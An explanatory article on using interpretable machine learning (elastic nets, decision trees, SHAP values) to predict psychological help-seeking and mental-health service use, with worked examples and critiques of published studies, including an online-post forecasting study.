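# Interpretable machine learning for predicting psychological help-seeking and mental-health service use

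## What does it mean to predict psychological help-seeking?

Psychological help-seeking means asking another person, or a service, for help with a psychological problem. Predicting it means estimating, from data about people or past demand, how many people will ask, who will ask, or who will come to need urgent care. Researchers increasingly make these estimates with machine learning, in which a program learns a prediction rule from past examples. Such rules can be too complicated for anyone to follow, so many researchers add interpretable methods, which show what information drives a prediction.

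Researchers try to predict help-seeking because many people who need care go without it. *World mental health today* (2025), a World Health Organization (WHO) report, estimates that more than a billion people, nearly one in seven, live with a mental disorder. It also reports that only 9% of people with major depression get minimally adequate treatment, meaning a month of medication with four visits to a doctor, or eight visits of psychotherapy. In high-income countries, 27% do. WHO notes that not everyone with a disorder needs treatment, so not all of the other 91% needed it.

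The treatment gap is the share of people with a disorder who receive no treatment. Its size depends heavily on what counts as care. In *Mental health service coverage and gaps among adults in Europe*, Barbui, Alonso and colleagues (2025) distinguish between contact with a service, treatment, and treatment that improves health. Among Belgians with anxiety disorders, 35.7% received some treatment but only 11.2% received adequate treatment. The gap also varies by disorder and country. According to WHO's latest figures, in *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025*, service coverage for psychosis is 41% worldwide and 8% in low-income countries.

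*Effective Treatment for Mental and Substance Use Disorders in 21 Countries* (Vigo, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of nearly 57,000 people to find where people drop out on the way to effective treatment. According to *Only seven out of 100 people worldwide receive effective treatment* (Chow, 2025), a university news article, 46.5% of people who met the criteria for a disorder recognised that they needed treatment, and 34.1% of those turned to the medical system. This means about 16 in 100 people with a disorder made contact. After further losses following contact, 6.9% received effective treatment. Help-seeking research studies the stage before contact, where most of the losses occur.

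### From noticing a problem to asking for help

People usually go through several steps before they ask for help. *Breaking down barriers to mental healthcare access in prison* (2024) lists these as becoming aware of a problem, putting it into words that others understand, knowing where help exists, and being willing to talk about the problem there. The source of help may be formal, such as a psychologist or a family doctor, or informal, such as a friend.

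Researchers measure help-seeking at three points, which they call attitude, intention and behaviour. In *The help-seeking process and predictors of mental health care use among individuals*, Juergensen, Peter and colleagues (2024) measured all three in 1,368 adults in Germany with untreated depressive symptoms. For attitude, participants agreed or disagreed with ten statements, such as that emotional difficulties tend to sort themselves out. For intention, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to turn to each of fifteen people or institutions. For behaviour, the researchers asked them after three and six months whom they had turned to. Of the 983 people in the follow-up data, 317 (32%) had gone to a professional about their psychological complaints, most of them to a family doctor, and 529 (54%) had turned to family, friends or colleagues.

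Intention was the best predictor of professional help-seeking in that study, but intending to seek help is far from the same as seeking it. In one survey of people with probable eating disorders, cited in *Intersectionality in help-seeking for eating disorders* (2025), 55.8% intended to seek treatment and 12% had ever received any. The gap is large, but the first figure concerns future treatment and the second past treatment, so they don't show how many people failed to act on their intention.

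Most of the vocabulary comes from two theories. In the theory of planned behaviour, by the psychologist Icek Ajzen, intention directly precedes action and is shaped by three things: the person's attitude to the act, the social approval or disapproval they expect (subjective norms), and how easy they think the act would be (perceived behavioural control). *Beliefs that explain mental health help-seeking intention among older men* (2025) gives examples of these beliefs. The men hoped for new solutions and for someone to listen, but worried about stigma. 74% expected their family to approve. The factors they mentioned that affect control were money, available treatment and referral.

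Ronald Andersen's behavioural model of health services use sorts the causes of service use into predisposing factors (age, gender, education, beliefs), enabling factors (resources and access) and need factors (how severe the person or a clinician judges the problem to be). Conde, Xavier and Conceição (2026) arranged seventeen European studies under these headings in *Determinants of mental health help-seeking in Europe*. Men were less likely than women to seek professional care in four of the studies. Only three studies reported on enabling factors, and sixteen observed people at a single point in time, so there is little European evidence on whether access changes help-seeking.

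The choice of theory affects which predictors a model includes. A researcher who follows Ajzen will want to ask people about their beliefs, which takes a survey. Many of the predictors in Andersen's model, such as age, insurance and earlier diagnoses, are already in administrative records.

### Distress, need, help-seeking and service use

Distress, need, help-seeking and service use are different things, but studies in this field often use the terms interchangeably. A woman who sleeps badly, cries most days and scores high on a depression questionnaire is in distress. She has a need if she thinks she requires care or if a clinical measure indicates that she does, and the two judgements may disagree. She seeks help when she rings a practice or tells her sister. Service use begins only when the practice sees her, and it then appears in a record or in her answer to a later survey.

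People drop out between each of these steps and the next. Peitz, Vogelgesang and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Unmet Need for Mental Healthcare Among Adults in Germany*, surveyed 6,558 adults insured by a large health insurer. About 18% had felt in the past year that they might need professional help, and 57% of those had not sought it. Of that 57%, 72% wanted to deal with the problem on their own, 19% cited long waiting times and 17% had not found a practitioner.

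The severity of people's distress can predict whether they feel they need treatment without predicting whether those who feel that need get it. *Treatment rates and barriers to mental health service utilisation among university students* (2023) reports that 82% of South African university students with severe problems felt they needed treatment, compared with 40% of those with mild ones. Among students who felt the need, about 35% got treatment whether their problems were mild, moderate or severe. In this population, severity would therefore help predict treatment mainly because students with more severe problems are more likely to feel they need it.

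Conversely, some epidemiological studies find that nearly half of the people who use health services for mental-health reasons had no diagnosed disorder in the previous year, as *Help Received for Perceived Needs Related to Mental Health* (2015) notes. Service use is therefore a measurable but rather loose proxy for need.

Some studies treat seeking help and receiving care as the same thing. Peitz and colleagues asked people whether they had "sought professional help" and treated a yes as use of healthcare. Their answers matched insurance records fairly well. Of those who said they had sought help, 71% had seen a mental-health professional, and 77% of those with an unmet need had no mental-health care on record. Still, 8% of those who said they had not sought help had seen such a professional. *Who Is Getting the Help They Need?* (Donnelly, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead measured use and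 described it as seeking. It counted young American adults as users of care if they answered yes to any of three questions, about an overnight stay, outpatient treatment or counselling, and prescribed medication. Its summary then describes some groups as less likely to "seek care". The study would correctly count someone who had asked for therapy but spent the year on a waiting list as receiving no care, but would wrongly treat them as not having sought it.

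### How many people, or which person

Forecasting how many people will ask for help, such as the number of calls to a crisis line next Tuesday or referrals in a district next year, is different from estimating the probability that a particular person will ask. Doing one well doesn't mean doing the other well. In the German follow-up, 32% of the participants went to a professional. Anyone who knew that rate in advance could have predicted that about 320 of a thousand similar people would do so, and planned appointments accordingly, without knowing which ones. Errors about individuals tend to cancel out in a total, so a forecast of the total can be accurate even when many of the individual predictions are wrong.

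In machine learning, "predict" can also legitimately refer to either future or past behavior. Juergensen and colleagues made a forecast, because they collected their information first and learned up to six months later who had sought help. Donnelly and colleagues took both the information and the record of help-seeking from the same interview, in which people reported on the past year, so their model sorts people by what they have already done.

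### Training and testing a model

Nearly all of this work uses supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known outcomes. The researcher starts with a table where each row is a person, a day or a district. Some columns are features, the input variables, such as age, type of insurance or a depression score. One column is the target, the outcome to predict, such as whether the person saw a therapist within the year. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its output as close as possible to the known targets. The trained model can then estimate the target for a new row where it is missing.

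A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data and then predict poorly for everyone else. Researchers guard against this by judging the model only on held-out data, which they keep out of training. A single split may make the model look better or worse than it is, so they often repeat the process with different splits and average the results, which is called cross-validation. Juergensen and colleagues did this a hundred times for each outcome, each time training on 80% of the participants and testing on the other 20%.

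Researchers must also choose settings for most models, such as how heavily to penalise complexity. If they pick the settings that do best on the test rows, those rows have influenced the model. Nested cross-validation, which the German team used, avoids this by choosing the settings in a separate round of splits inside the training portion. Even then, the test rows come from the same survey as the training rows, so good results on them are weak evidence that the model would predict well in another country or a later year.

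### Measures of accuracy

To illustrate the measures that apply to individuals, suppose that 100 of 1,000 students will go to the counselling service this year. A model flags 200 students as likely to go, and 70 of them do.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (area under the curve) | Probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | At 0.80, a student who will go gets a higher score than one who won't in 80 of 100 random pairs |
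| Sensitivity | Share of people with the outcome whom the model flags | 70 of the 100 who go: 70% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the outcome whom the model leaves alone | 770 of the 900 who don't go: 86% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome | 70 of the 200 flagged: 35% |
| Mean absolute error | Average size of a forecast's misses, in the units of the forecast | Misses of 5, 8 and 2 calls on three days: 5 calls |
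| Explained variance (R²) | How much smaller the squared errors are than if one guessed the average every time | At 0.30, they are 30% smaller |

Explained variance suits outcomes measured on a scale, such as an intention score. It is lower on held-out data than on the training data, and it falls below zero when the model predicts worse than guessing the average would. Older psychological studies mostly report fit to the training data, so their values are not comparable with those from held-out data.

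Positive predictive value deserves the most attention because it depends on how common the outcome is. If only 10 of the 1,000 students in the example went, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would catch 7 of them and wrongly flag about 143 others, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be right. The AUC would not reveal this, because it does not change with the number of positive cases. The problem is worse for rarer outcomes, such as psychiatric emergencies, which are much less common than counselling appointments.

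### Why researchers want explanations

A planner who learns only that few people in a district will use mental-health services next year can't do much with that prediction. If people there want to cope alone, as most of the Germans with unmet need did, new clinics may go underused. If they have given up on the waiting list, an awareness campaign will only lengthen it. *Interventions to improve mental health help-seeking attitudes, intentions and behaviors* (2026) notes that more services do not guarantee more use, because some barriers lie with potential users and others with supply. Similarly, a clinician would talk differently with a patient flagged because of a recent admission than with one flagged because of age and postcode. For reasons like these, Donnelly and colleagues consider interpretability as important as accuracy when the results are meant for clinicians and policymakers.

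Researchers also predict help-seeking to learn which factors matter most. Conde and colleagues criticise much of the earlier work for looking at only a few factors at a time, which makes their importance hard to compare. Machine learning models can use many at once. The German team, for example, planned to include 63 features in its model of behaviour, from stigma to knowledge of local services. With that many features, some of them closely related, researchers need a way to see which ones the model relies on. One option is a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a sequence of questions. Another is to train a complex model and then explain its predictions, for instance with SHAP values, which assign each feature a share of a prediction. Donnelly and colleagues combined the two, using SHAP to pick out the strongest of 23 features and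 then building a decision tree from those.

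## How do interpretable models explain a prediction?

A reader can see how a simple enough model makes a prediction by reading the model itself, but a complex model needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish predictive accuracy (how well a model captures the relationships in the data) from descriptive accuracy (how well an explanation captures what the model has learned). Restricting a model to a readable form can reduce its predictive accuracy. Explaining a complex model after training leaves its predictions unchanged, but the explanation may have low descriptive accuracy.

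### Weighted sums and the elastic net

The simplest readable model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the target is a score, such as the intention to seek help, the sum is the prediction. If the target is a yes or no, logistic regression converts the sum into a probability. Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that medicine already uses hundreds of scoring systems, which are weighted sums whose weights are whole-number points that a doctor can add up by hand.

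With dozens of features, ordinary regression gives nearly every one some weight, and many of those weights reflect chance. Regularised regression counters this by adding a penalty for large weights to the errors that training tries to minimise. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, combined two penalties, so that training minimises:

squared errors + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights) + λ₁ × (sum of absolute weights)

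The researcher sets λ₁ and λ₂, usually by cross-validation. The λ₂ penalty shrinks all weights by the same proportion. The λ₁ penalty moves each weight toward zero by a fixed amount, and features whose weights reach zero drop out of the model.

When the features share a common scale and don't correlate with one another, the basic version of the elastic net takes the size of each ordinary regression weight, subtracts λ₁/2, replaces any negative result with zero, divides by 1 + λ₂ and restores the original sign. Suppose λ₁ is 2, λ₂ is 1, and ordinary regression gives weights of 3.0 for depression, −1.6 for wanting to cope alone and 0.7 for age. The weight for depression becomes (3.0 − 1) / 2 = 1.0, and the weight for coping alone becomes −(1.6 − 1) / 2 = −0.3. Age gets a weight of 0 because 0.7 is less than 1. Zou and Hastie found that shrinking the weights twice often hurt the predictions,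 so the final version multiplies them by 1 + λ₂, which gives 2.0, −0.6 and 0.

The two penalties treat correlated features differently. With the λ₁ penalty alone, a method known as the lasso, training tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others, and which one it keeps can depend on chance variation in the data. The λ₂ penalty pulls the weights of correlated features together, and identical features get identical weights. If a survey contains two similar depression questionnaires, the lasso may therefore keep only one and make the other look unimportant, while the elastic net will usually keep or drop both. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting the weights at all if small changes in the data change which features the model keeps.

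### Decision trees and additive models

Each question in a decision tree splits people into two groups, and everyone in the same final group gets the same prediction. In *Why Young People With Eating Disorder Symptoms Do Not Seek Help*, Stadler, Moessner and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree on 1,273 people in Germany aged 12 to 25 with substantial eating disorder symptoms. They used it to predict whether someone had ever sought help for a mental-health problem from a formal source, such as a psychotherapist, doctor or school counsellor. In this sample, 77.3% had not.

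The training algorithm compares possible splits and keeps the one that makes the resulting groups most uniform. It measures this with the Gini impurity, which for a yes-or-no target is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of the group with the outcome. The impurity is 0 if everyone or no one in the group has the outcome and 0.5 if half do. For the whole sample, the impurity was 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 0.351. The first split was on a suicidality scale from 0 to 5. Of the 752 people who scored 3 or less, 15.6% had sought help, compared with 33% of the 521 who scored higher. This split lowered the average impurity only slightly, to 0.337, by the plain formula, which ignores the extra weight the researchers gave to missing a help-seeker. The algorithm then repeated the search within each group, and the researchers required at least 50 people in every final group.

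To get a prediction from the tree, one follows three of a person's answers down the branches, and those answers fully explain the prediction. Suppose a girl scores 4 on suicidality. Her branch next splits on psychological openness, which includes the willingness to acknowledge a psychological problem. She scores 20 on a scale from 0 to 32, above the cut-off of 16, so the last split is on body mass index. Hers is below the 10th percentile for her age, which puts her in a group of 55 people, 67.3% of whom had sought help. A boy with low suicidality, few emotional problems and no acquaintance with a mental illness would be in a group of 191 people, 4.7% of whom had sought help.

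This tree is easy to read but not very accurate. It classified 70% of the sample correctly, whereas predicting that nobody had sought help would have been right for 77.3%. The researchers accepted this because they had weighted missing a help-seeker three times as heavily as wrongly flagging someone. The tree found 174 of the 289 help-seekers, and 39% of the people it flagged had sought help. Some may have done so before their eating disorder began, so the tree is better at describing who has sought help than at predicting who will.

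A readable tree doesn't show everything related to the target. Depressive symptoms ranked third in importance among the 21 features but do not appear in the tree. As Stadler and colleagues explain, a feature can drop out if it correlates strongly with one that the tree already uses. The algorithm also chooses splits one at a time, which need not produce the best tree overall. Rudin notes that such methods may use 200 conditions where 5 would be equally accurate. Newer algorithms optimise the whole model at once, minimising the error rate plus a penalty for each condition. With a penalty of 0.01, a condition stays only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

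Additive models replace each weight in a weighted sum with a curve, so the contribution of a depression score might rise steeply up to a score of 15 and then level off. The prediction is the sum of the curves' heights at a person's values, and a reader needs only one graph per feature. In a plain additive model, however, a feature contributes the same amount for everyone with the same value. In the German tree, body mass index mattered only for people with high suicidality and high openness, about 18% of the sample. An additive model would miss this pattern unless the researcher added a joint term for those features.

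### Why forests and boosted trees need a separate explanation

A random forest trains hundreds of trees on random samples of the data and averages their predictions. Boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each to the errors of the trees before it. A person can read one of these trees but can't follow hundreds at once.

*Integrated Psychological–Behavioral Predictive Model Using Explainable Machine Learning* (Abuhekmah and Khatatbeh, 2026) compared an elastic net, a random forest and boosted trees for predicting how well 225 psychiatric patients in Saudi Arabia kept to their medication. The random forest did best, explaining 40% of the variance in held-out data, with a mean absolute error of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 8. SHAP values showed that its predictions depended most on patients' beliefs that medicines are harmful and their concerns about the medicines they were taking. However,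 the adherence scale also included questions about attitudes to medication, so this result may partly reflect overlap between those questions and the belief measures.

### The Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They took the underlying formula from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among players who contribute in combination. In SHAP the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction. The value for feature i is:

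φᵢ = sum over all groups S of [ s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i for this person.
- n is the number of features in the model.
- S is any group of features that leaves out i, including the empty group, and s is the number of features in S.
- v(S) is the average prediction given only this person's values for the features in S, while the other features vary. For the empty group it is the overall average prediction.
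- v(S with i) − v(S) is the change in that average once the person's value for feature i is added.
- The fraction is the weight for group S. If one added the features in random order, it would be the probability that exactly the features in S came before i. The exclamation mark means a factorial: 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is 1.

Suppose a model predicts service use from depression score and type of insurance, and its average predicted chance is 0.45. For one person, the prediction is 0.60 given only the depression score, 0.50 given only the type of insurance, and 0.69 given both. With two features, each weight is 0! × 1! / 2! = 1/2, so a feature's SHAP value is the average of how much the prediction changes when that feature is added first and when it is added second.

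| Order | Change from depression | Change from insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Depression first | 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 | 0.69 − 0.60 = 0.09 |
| Insurance first | 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 | 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The two values add up to 0.24, the difference between 0.45 and 0.69. On their own, depression and insurance raise the prediction by 0.15 and 0.05, a total of 0.20. The other 0.04 arises only from the combination, and SHAP splits it equally between them. The values don't show this interaction, because a model in which depression always added 0.17 for this person and insurance always added 0.07 would produce the same explanation.

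Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing credit has three properties: the credits add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets none, and a feature's credit never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. This is a good argument for the division rule, but it doesn't determine how to calculate v(S), the average prediction when some features are unknown. Several of the weaknesses below come from that calculation.

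The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. The 23 features that Donnelly and colleagues used form more than eight million groups, so software estimates the SHAP values from a sample of groups or uses shortcuts designed for trees. For a weighted sum with uncorrelated features, the exact SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. If each point on a depression questionnaire adds 0.02 to the prediction, a person who scores 18 where the average is 10 has a SHAP value of 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 for depression.

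### From one person to a ranking

A waterfall plot shows the explanation for one person. It starts at the average prediction and adds one bar per feature until it reaches the prediction for that person. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) includes one for a patient, with red bars for features that raised the predicted risk and blue bars for those that lowered it. In the plot for the invented example, the depression bar would run from 0.45 to 0.62 and the insurance bar from 0.62 to 0.69.

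A summary plot shows the SHAP values of everyone in the data. Each feature has a row, and each person is a dot in that row. The more the feature raised a person's prediction, the further right their dot is. The dot's colour shows whether the person's value for the feature was high or low. If the dots on the right of the depression row mostly belong to people with high scores, higher depression scores generally raise the prediction.

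A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail by plotting each person's value for it against its SHAP value. A bend in the dots can indicate, for example, that increases in depression stop changing the prediction above some score. If people with the same score have widely differing SHAP values, other features are changing how depression affects the prediction. A partial dependence plot shows something similar without SHAP. The researcher sets everyone's depression score to 5, averages the model's predictions, and then does the same for 6, 7 and so on.

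To rank features, researchers usually average the absolute SHAP values over all people. If depression gets +0.17, −0.20 and +0.05 for three people, the mean absolute value is 0.14. A plain average would be close to zero because the positive and negative values nearly cancel out. The ranking therefore shows how much a feature moves predictions, but not in which direction. It can also hide features that matter greatly for a few people. If a recent admission adds 0.30 for 2 patients in 100 and almost nothing for the rest, its average is about 0.006. It will probably rank low, even though it may be decisive for those two patients' predictions.

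How to read a SHAP value also depends on its scale. *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease* ranked terms in Chinese clinical notes using SHAP values in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability to the probability of its absence). On that scale, a value of 0.17 does not mean a change of 17 percentage points in the predicted probability. *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* also warns that mean absolute SHAP values are not probabilities, odds ratios or causal effects.

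### Correlated features

When two features carry nearly the same information, their SHAP values depend on how the method fills in features it treats as unknown. Suppose a survey contains two almost identical depression questionnaires, A and B, and the model uses only A. A person's score on A raises the prediction from 0.45 to 0.65. One version of SHAP accounts for the correlation. Because B reveals A, knowing B alone also moves the average prediction to 0.65, so each questionnaire gets 0.10, although the model never uses B. Another version treats the features as independent, as much of the software does to save computation, and gives A the full 0.20 and B nothing. Both calculations are correct, but the first shows what each questionnaire reveals about the prediction, while the second shows which inputs the model uses.

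The second version also has a problem when the model uses both questionnaires, because the split of importance between them is partly accidental. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that SHAP sometimes divides the importance between two correlated features and sometimes gives one a positive value and the other a negative one.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that in 68% of 77 public datasets, feature rankings were unstable when the same model was retrained with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). It also proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, in the sense of ranking every feature. For example, one training run may rely on questionnaire A and the next on questionnaire B, with equal accuracy. A ranking faithful to each run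 must put A first one time and B first the next, so it isn't stable. The alternative is to average over many retrained models and report a tie. Help-seeking studies often include several overlapping measures of distress, so reporting a tie is usually more honest.

A feature can also receive credit without having any relationship to the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call such features suppressors. Suppose a distress questionnaire measures real distress plus a person's habit of choosing extreme answers, and this habit has nothing to do with service use. A good model would subtract the habit from the questionnaire score to get a cleaner measure of distress. SHAP would then give the habit a negative value for people who have it strongly, and a reader might conclude that people who choose extreme answers use fewer services. A readable model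 has the same problem, because it would also give the habit a large weight. Readers need some knowledge of how the features relate to one another to interpret either kind of model safely.

### Baselines and local behaviour

A SHAP value compares a person with a reference group, so an explanation is incomplete unless it names that group. A different group can reverse the value's sign. For the person who scores 18 on the depression questionnaire, where each point has a weight of 0.02, depression gets +0.16 when the reference group is a general population with an average score of 10. The same score in the same model gets −0.08 when the reference group is clinic patients with an average of 22.

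A positive SHAP value also doesn't mean that a higher value of the feature would raise the prediction, though many readers interpret it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that this kind of inference can be no better than random guessing. The result applies to reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, and to methods such as SHAP whose credits add up to the prediction and which treat a sum of models as the sum of their explanations. For example, suppose a model uses only the depression score, and its predictions rise up to a score of 15 and then fall. The average prediction is 0.45, and the prediction is 0.60 at a score of 18 and 0.56 at 20. Someone who scores 18 gets +0.15 for depression, yet a higher score would lower the prediction. Even in a weighted sum, a feature with a negative weight gets a positive SHAP value whenever the person's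 value is below average, but the sign of the weight shows the direction for every score.

Anyone with access to the model can answer such questions directly by changing the score from 18 to 20, leaving everything else the same, and checking the new prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends repeated queries like this once the user has decided exactly what they want to know.

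### Disagreement and manipulation

Different methods can give different explanations of the same prediction. LIME makes many small changes to a person's data and fits a weighted sum to the resulting predictions. Its explanation depends on how large the changes are and how much weight nearby cases get, and Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings don't produce Shapley values. Permutation importance instead measures how much accuracy drops when one feature's values are shuffled between people. A feature can have large SHAP values and low permutation importance if it moves the predictions without making them more accurate.

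*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* recommends checking SHAP results against other methods, which is sensible because disagreement is a warning. But Haufe and colleagues note that most of these methods assume the features are independent, so agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Someone who wants a particular explanation can exploit these disagreements by choosing the method that gives it. They can also build a model that deceives the method. The version of SHAP that assumes features are independent tests the model on mixtures of different people's data, many of them unrealistic, such as a 13-year-old with a pension. A dishonest provider could write one rule for realistic cases that relies on postcode and another for unrealistic ones that ignores it. SHAP would then give postcode little credit, although postcode decides the predictions for real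 people, and an auditor who saw only the SHAP values would not notice. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, list this kind of manipulation among SHAP's known weaknesses, along with instability for complex models.

### Readable models or post-hoc explanations?

Rudin argues that people should not use complex models for high-stakes decisions when a readable one would do. Her main claim is that readable models are usually about as accurate when the data form a table of meaningful features. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those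 of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending from more than 130 factors.

Rudin also argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful, since otherwise it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten. This objection applies most clearly to explanations that imitate a complex model with a simpler one. SHAP values always add up to the prediction, so they are not wrong in that sense, but they reduce a complex model's behaviour to one number per feature, and many different models can produce the same numbers.

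Two of Rudin's practical arguments for interpretable models matter particularly in mental-health care. First, a clinician often knows something that isn't in the data, such as that a patient's partner has just left. With an interpretable model, the clinician can check whether the model already uses related information and adjust the result accordingly. Second, staff can make mistakes when entering long questionnaires. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, and in a complex model it is hard to tell whether the error affected the prediction.

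Recent health research gives some support to the claim about accuracy. *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* compared eight algorithms for predicting which stroke patients would reach hospital late, and tested them at a second hospital. The complex models distinguished late arrivals from other patients about as well as logistic regression did, so the study suggests that regression results may be more useful for communicating with health services. Abuhekmah and Khatatbeh's random forest did perform better, but their study had few patients and no test at another hospital, so it provides little evidence of a general advantage.

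There are also good arguments for post-hoc methods. Murdoch and colleagues consider them most useful where the relationships are too complex for a readable model to capture. If a model fits badly, even a clear explanation of it can mislead as much as a bad explanation of a model that fits well. Rudin accepts that readable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that complex models are useful for finding out how much accuracy is achievable.

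Post-hoc explanations are also good at exposing mistakes. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment and not the patient's condition. Rudin concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. In the study of Chinese clinical notes, one of the ten highest-ranked terms was "meniscus injury", which the researchers marked as a possible artefact. Finding such a feature doesn't require exact credits, only a ranking that puts it near the top.

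Social scientists mostly use these methods for exploration. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning*, use "interpretable" to mean post-hoc tools applied to complex models, and propose them as a complement to methods for establishing causes. Researchers use a complex model to find a pattern that predicts well, form a hypothesis from the explanation, and test it in a separate study. A misleading explanation then wastes some research effort but doesn't directly affect a patient.

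Günther and colleagues would keep post-hoc explanations but make their providers responsible for stating what the explanations mean. They propose adding an "explanation card" to each explanation, describing how stable it is and what conclusions a user may draw from it. In one example, the system advises a rejected loan applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. The card states that saving more would also work, but that opening a checking account or changing jobs could invalidate the advice. For SHAP, the card shows several explanations so that users can see how much they vary. It also indicates whether the values are informative about the prediction, since they may not be when the model contains strong interactions.

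For the tables of survey answers and clinical records that most help-seeking studies use, a researcher can reasonably start with an elastic net, an additive model or a short tree and compare it with a random forest or boosted trees on the same held-out data. If the complex model is clearly better, its explanations are worth having, provided that the researcher retrains it several times and reports only those that stay the same. Otherwise, there is little reason to explain it. Rudin proposes requiring a version of this comparison, in which anyone who introduces a complex model for high-stakes decisions reports how accurate an interpretable one was.

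## Can the demand for help be forecast for a whole population?

A service with several years of records can forecast its demand a few days or weeks ahead reasonably well. Demand on a given weekday is usually close to demand on the same day a week earlier, and forecasts that use little more than this pattern are hard to improve on. Adding other information, such as what help-seekers write about, infection counts or the weather, has mostly helped little. Estimating need in small regions, or demand several years ahead, has proved harder.

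### An early model of online help-seeking

One Psychology is a Chinese website where people describe a problem anonymously and counsellors reply. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Online Psychological Help-Seeking Behavior During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, scraped 54,797 of these posts, reasoning that anonymity avoids the usual concerns about consent. They trained models to predict the number of posts per day 1, 3, 7 and 14 days ahead, using four sets of features:

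- Word categories: LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts words from preset categories such as first-person pronouns, negative emotion and death, supplied 101 features.
- Topics: the frequency of seven psychological problems, such as social phobia and suicidal tendency, and seven influences, such as work, marriage and family.
- Covid-19 counts: new and cumulative cases and deaths in China.
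- Temporal features: outputs of Prophet, a forecasting tool that Facebook developed, fitted to the past number of posts.

To find the topics, doctoral students first collected seed words from questionnaires on depression and distress, an emotion dictionary and the site's own tags. A program called Word2vec then turned each word in the posts into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. The researchers kept the words whose lists were close to that of a seed word and averaged those lists for each post. A clustering algorithm grouped posts with similar averages, and people named the groups.

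Prophet treats a series as the sum of a long-term trend and repeating cycles, such as yearly and weekly ones, and extends them to make a forecast. The features included the trend, the yearly cycle, the sum of all the cycles, and the forecast itself, which by default is the trend plus the cycles. The model therefore had a complete forecast among its inputs, and the other features could help only by improving on it.

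The researchers compared five algorithms. Ordinary linear regression, with over a hundred features and no penalty for large weights, had an average error of 25 to 36 posts a day. Support vector regression, used here as a weighted sum with such a penalty, had an average error of 6.0 to 6.8. The random forest was slightly more accurate than support vector regression at 3 days and less accurate at 1, 7 and 14 days. The researchers still chose the forest for the rest of the analysis, so their SHAP values explain a model that was harder to interpret than the weighted sum and usually less accurate.

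### Comparison with Prophet alone

To find out whether all this helped, one has to compare the forest with Prophet's own forecast. The mean absolute errors, in posts per day, were:

| Days ahead | Forest, all four feature sets | Forest, best combination of sets | Prophet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.27 | 6.21 | 5.93 |
| 3 | 5.93 | 5.78 | 5.96 |
| 7 | 6.40 | 6.22 | 6.34 |
| 14 | 7.78 | 7.78 | 5.92 |

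The best combination had a lower error at 3 and 7 days, by less than a fifth of a post per day, and a higher error at 1 and 14 days. Even these small gains are slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best combination for each horizon after seeing the errors. With all four sets, the forest had a lower error only at 3 days. Liu and colleagues aimed to predict one or two weeks ahead because that is more useful in practice, but at two weeks the forest did much worse than Prophet.

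The forecasts had little room for improvement. If people decide independently whether to post, the daily number varies randomly around its expected value. Even a forecaster who knew the expected value exactly would miss by about 0.8 times its square root on average. When the expected value is 30, that is 0.8 × √30 ≈ 4.4 posts. Prophet missed by about 6, so better features could have removed at most about 1.5 posts of error.

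The reported errors may also be too low for both the forest and Prophet. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation but do not mention splitting the data by date. In an ordinary ten-fold split, a model can train on 27 and 29 February and be tested on 28 February, which is much easier than predicting a future day. They also don't mention refitting Prophet on the training data alone. If they fitted it once to the whole series, its trend for February 2020 already reflected the surge in posts that followed the outbreak. Prophet's error was the same at 1 day and 14 days, which suggests a single fit. A curve fitted only to earlier years could also hardly have anticipated the surge. This isn't proof, but it casts doubt on the paper's main example, in which the model predicted the peak of 28 February 2020 two weeks in advance.

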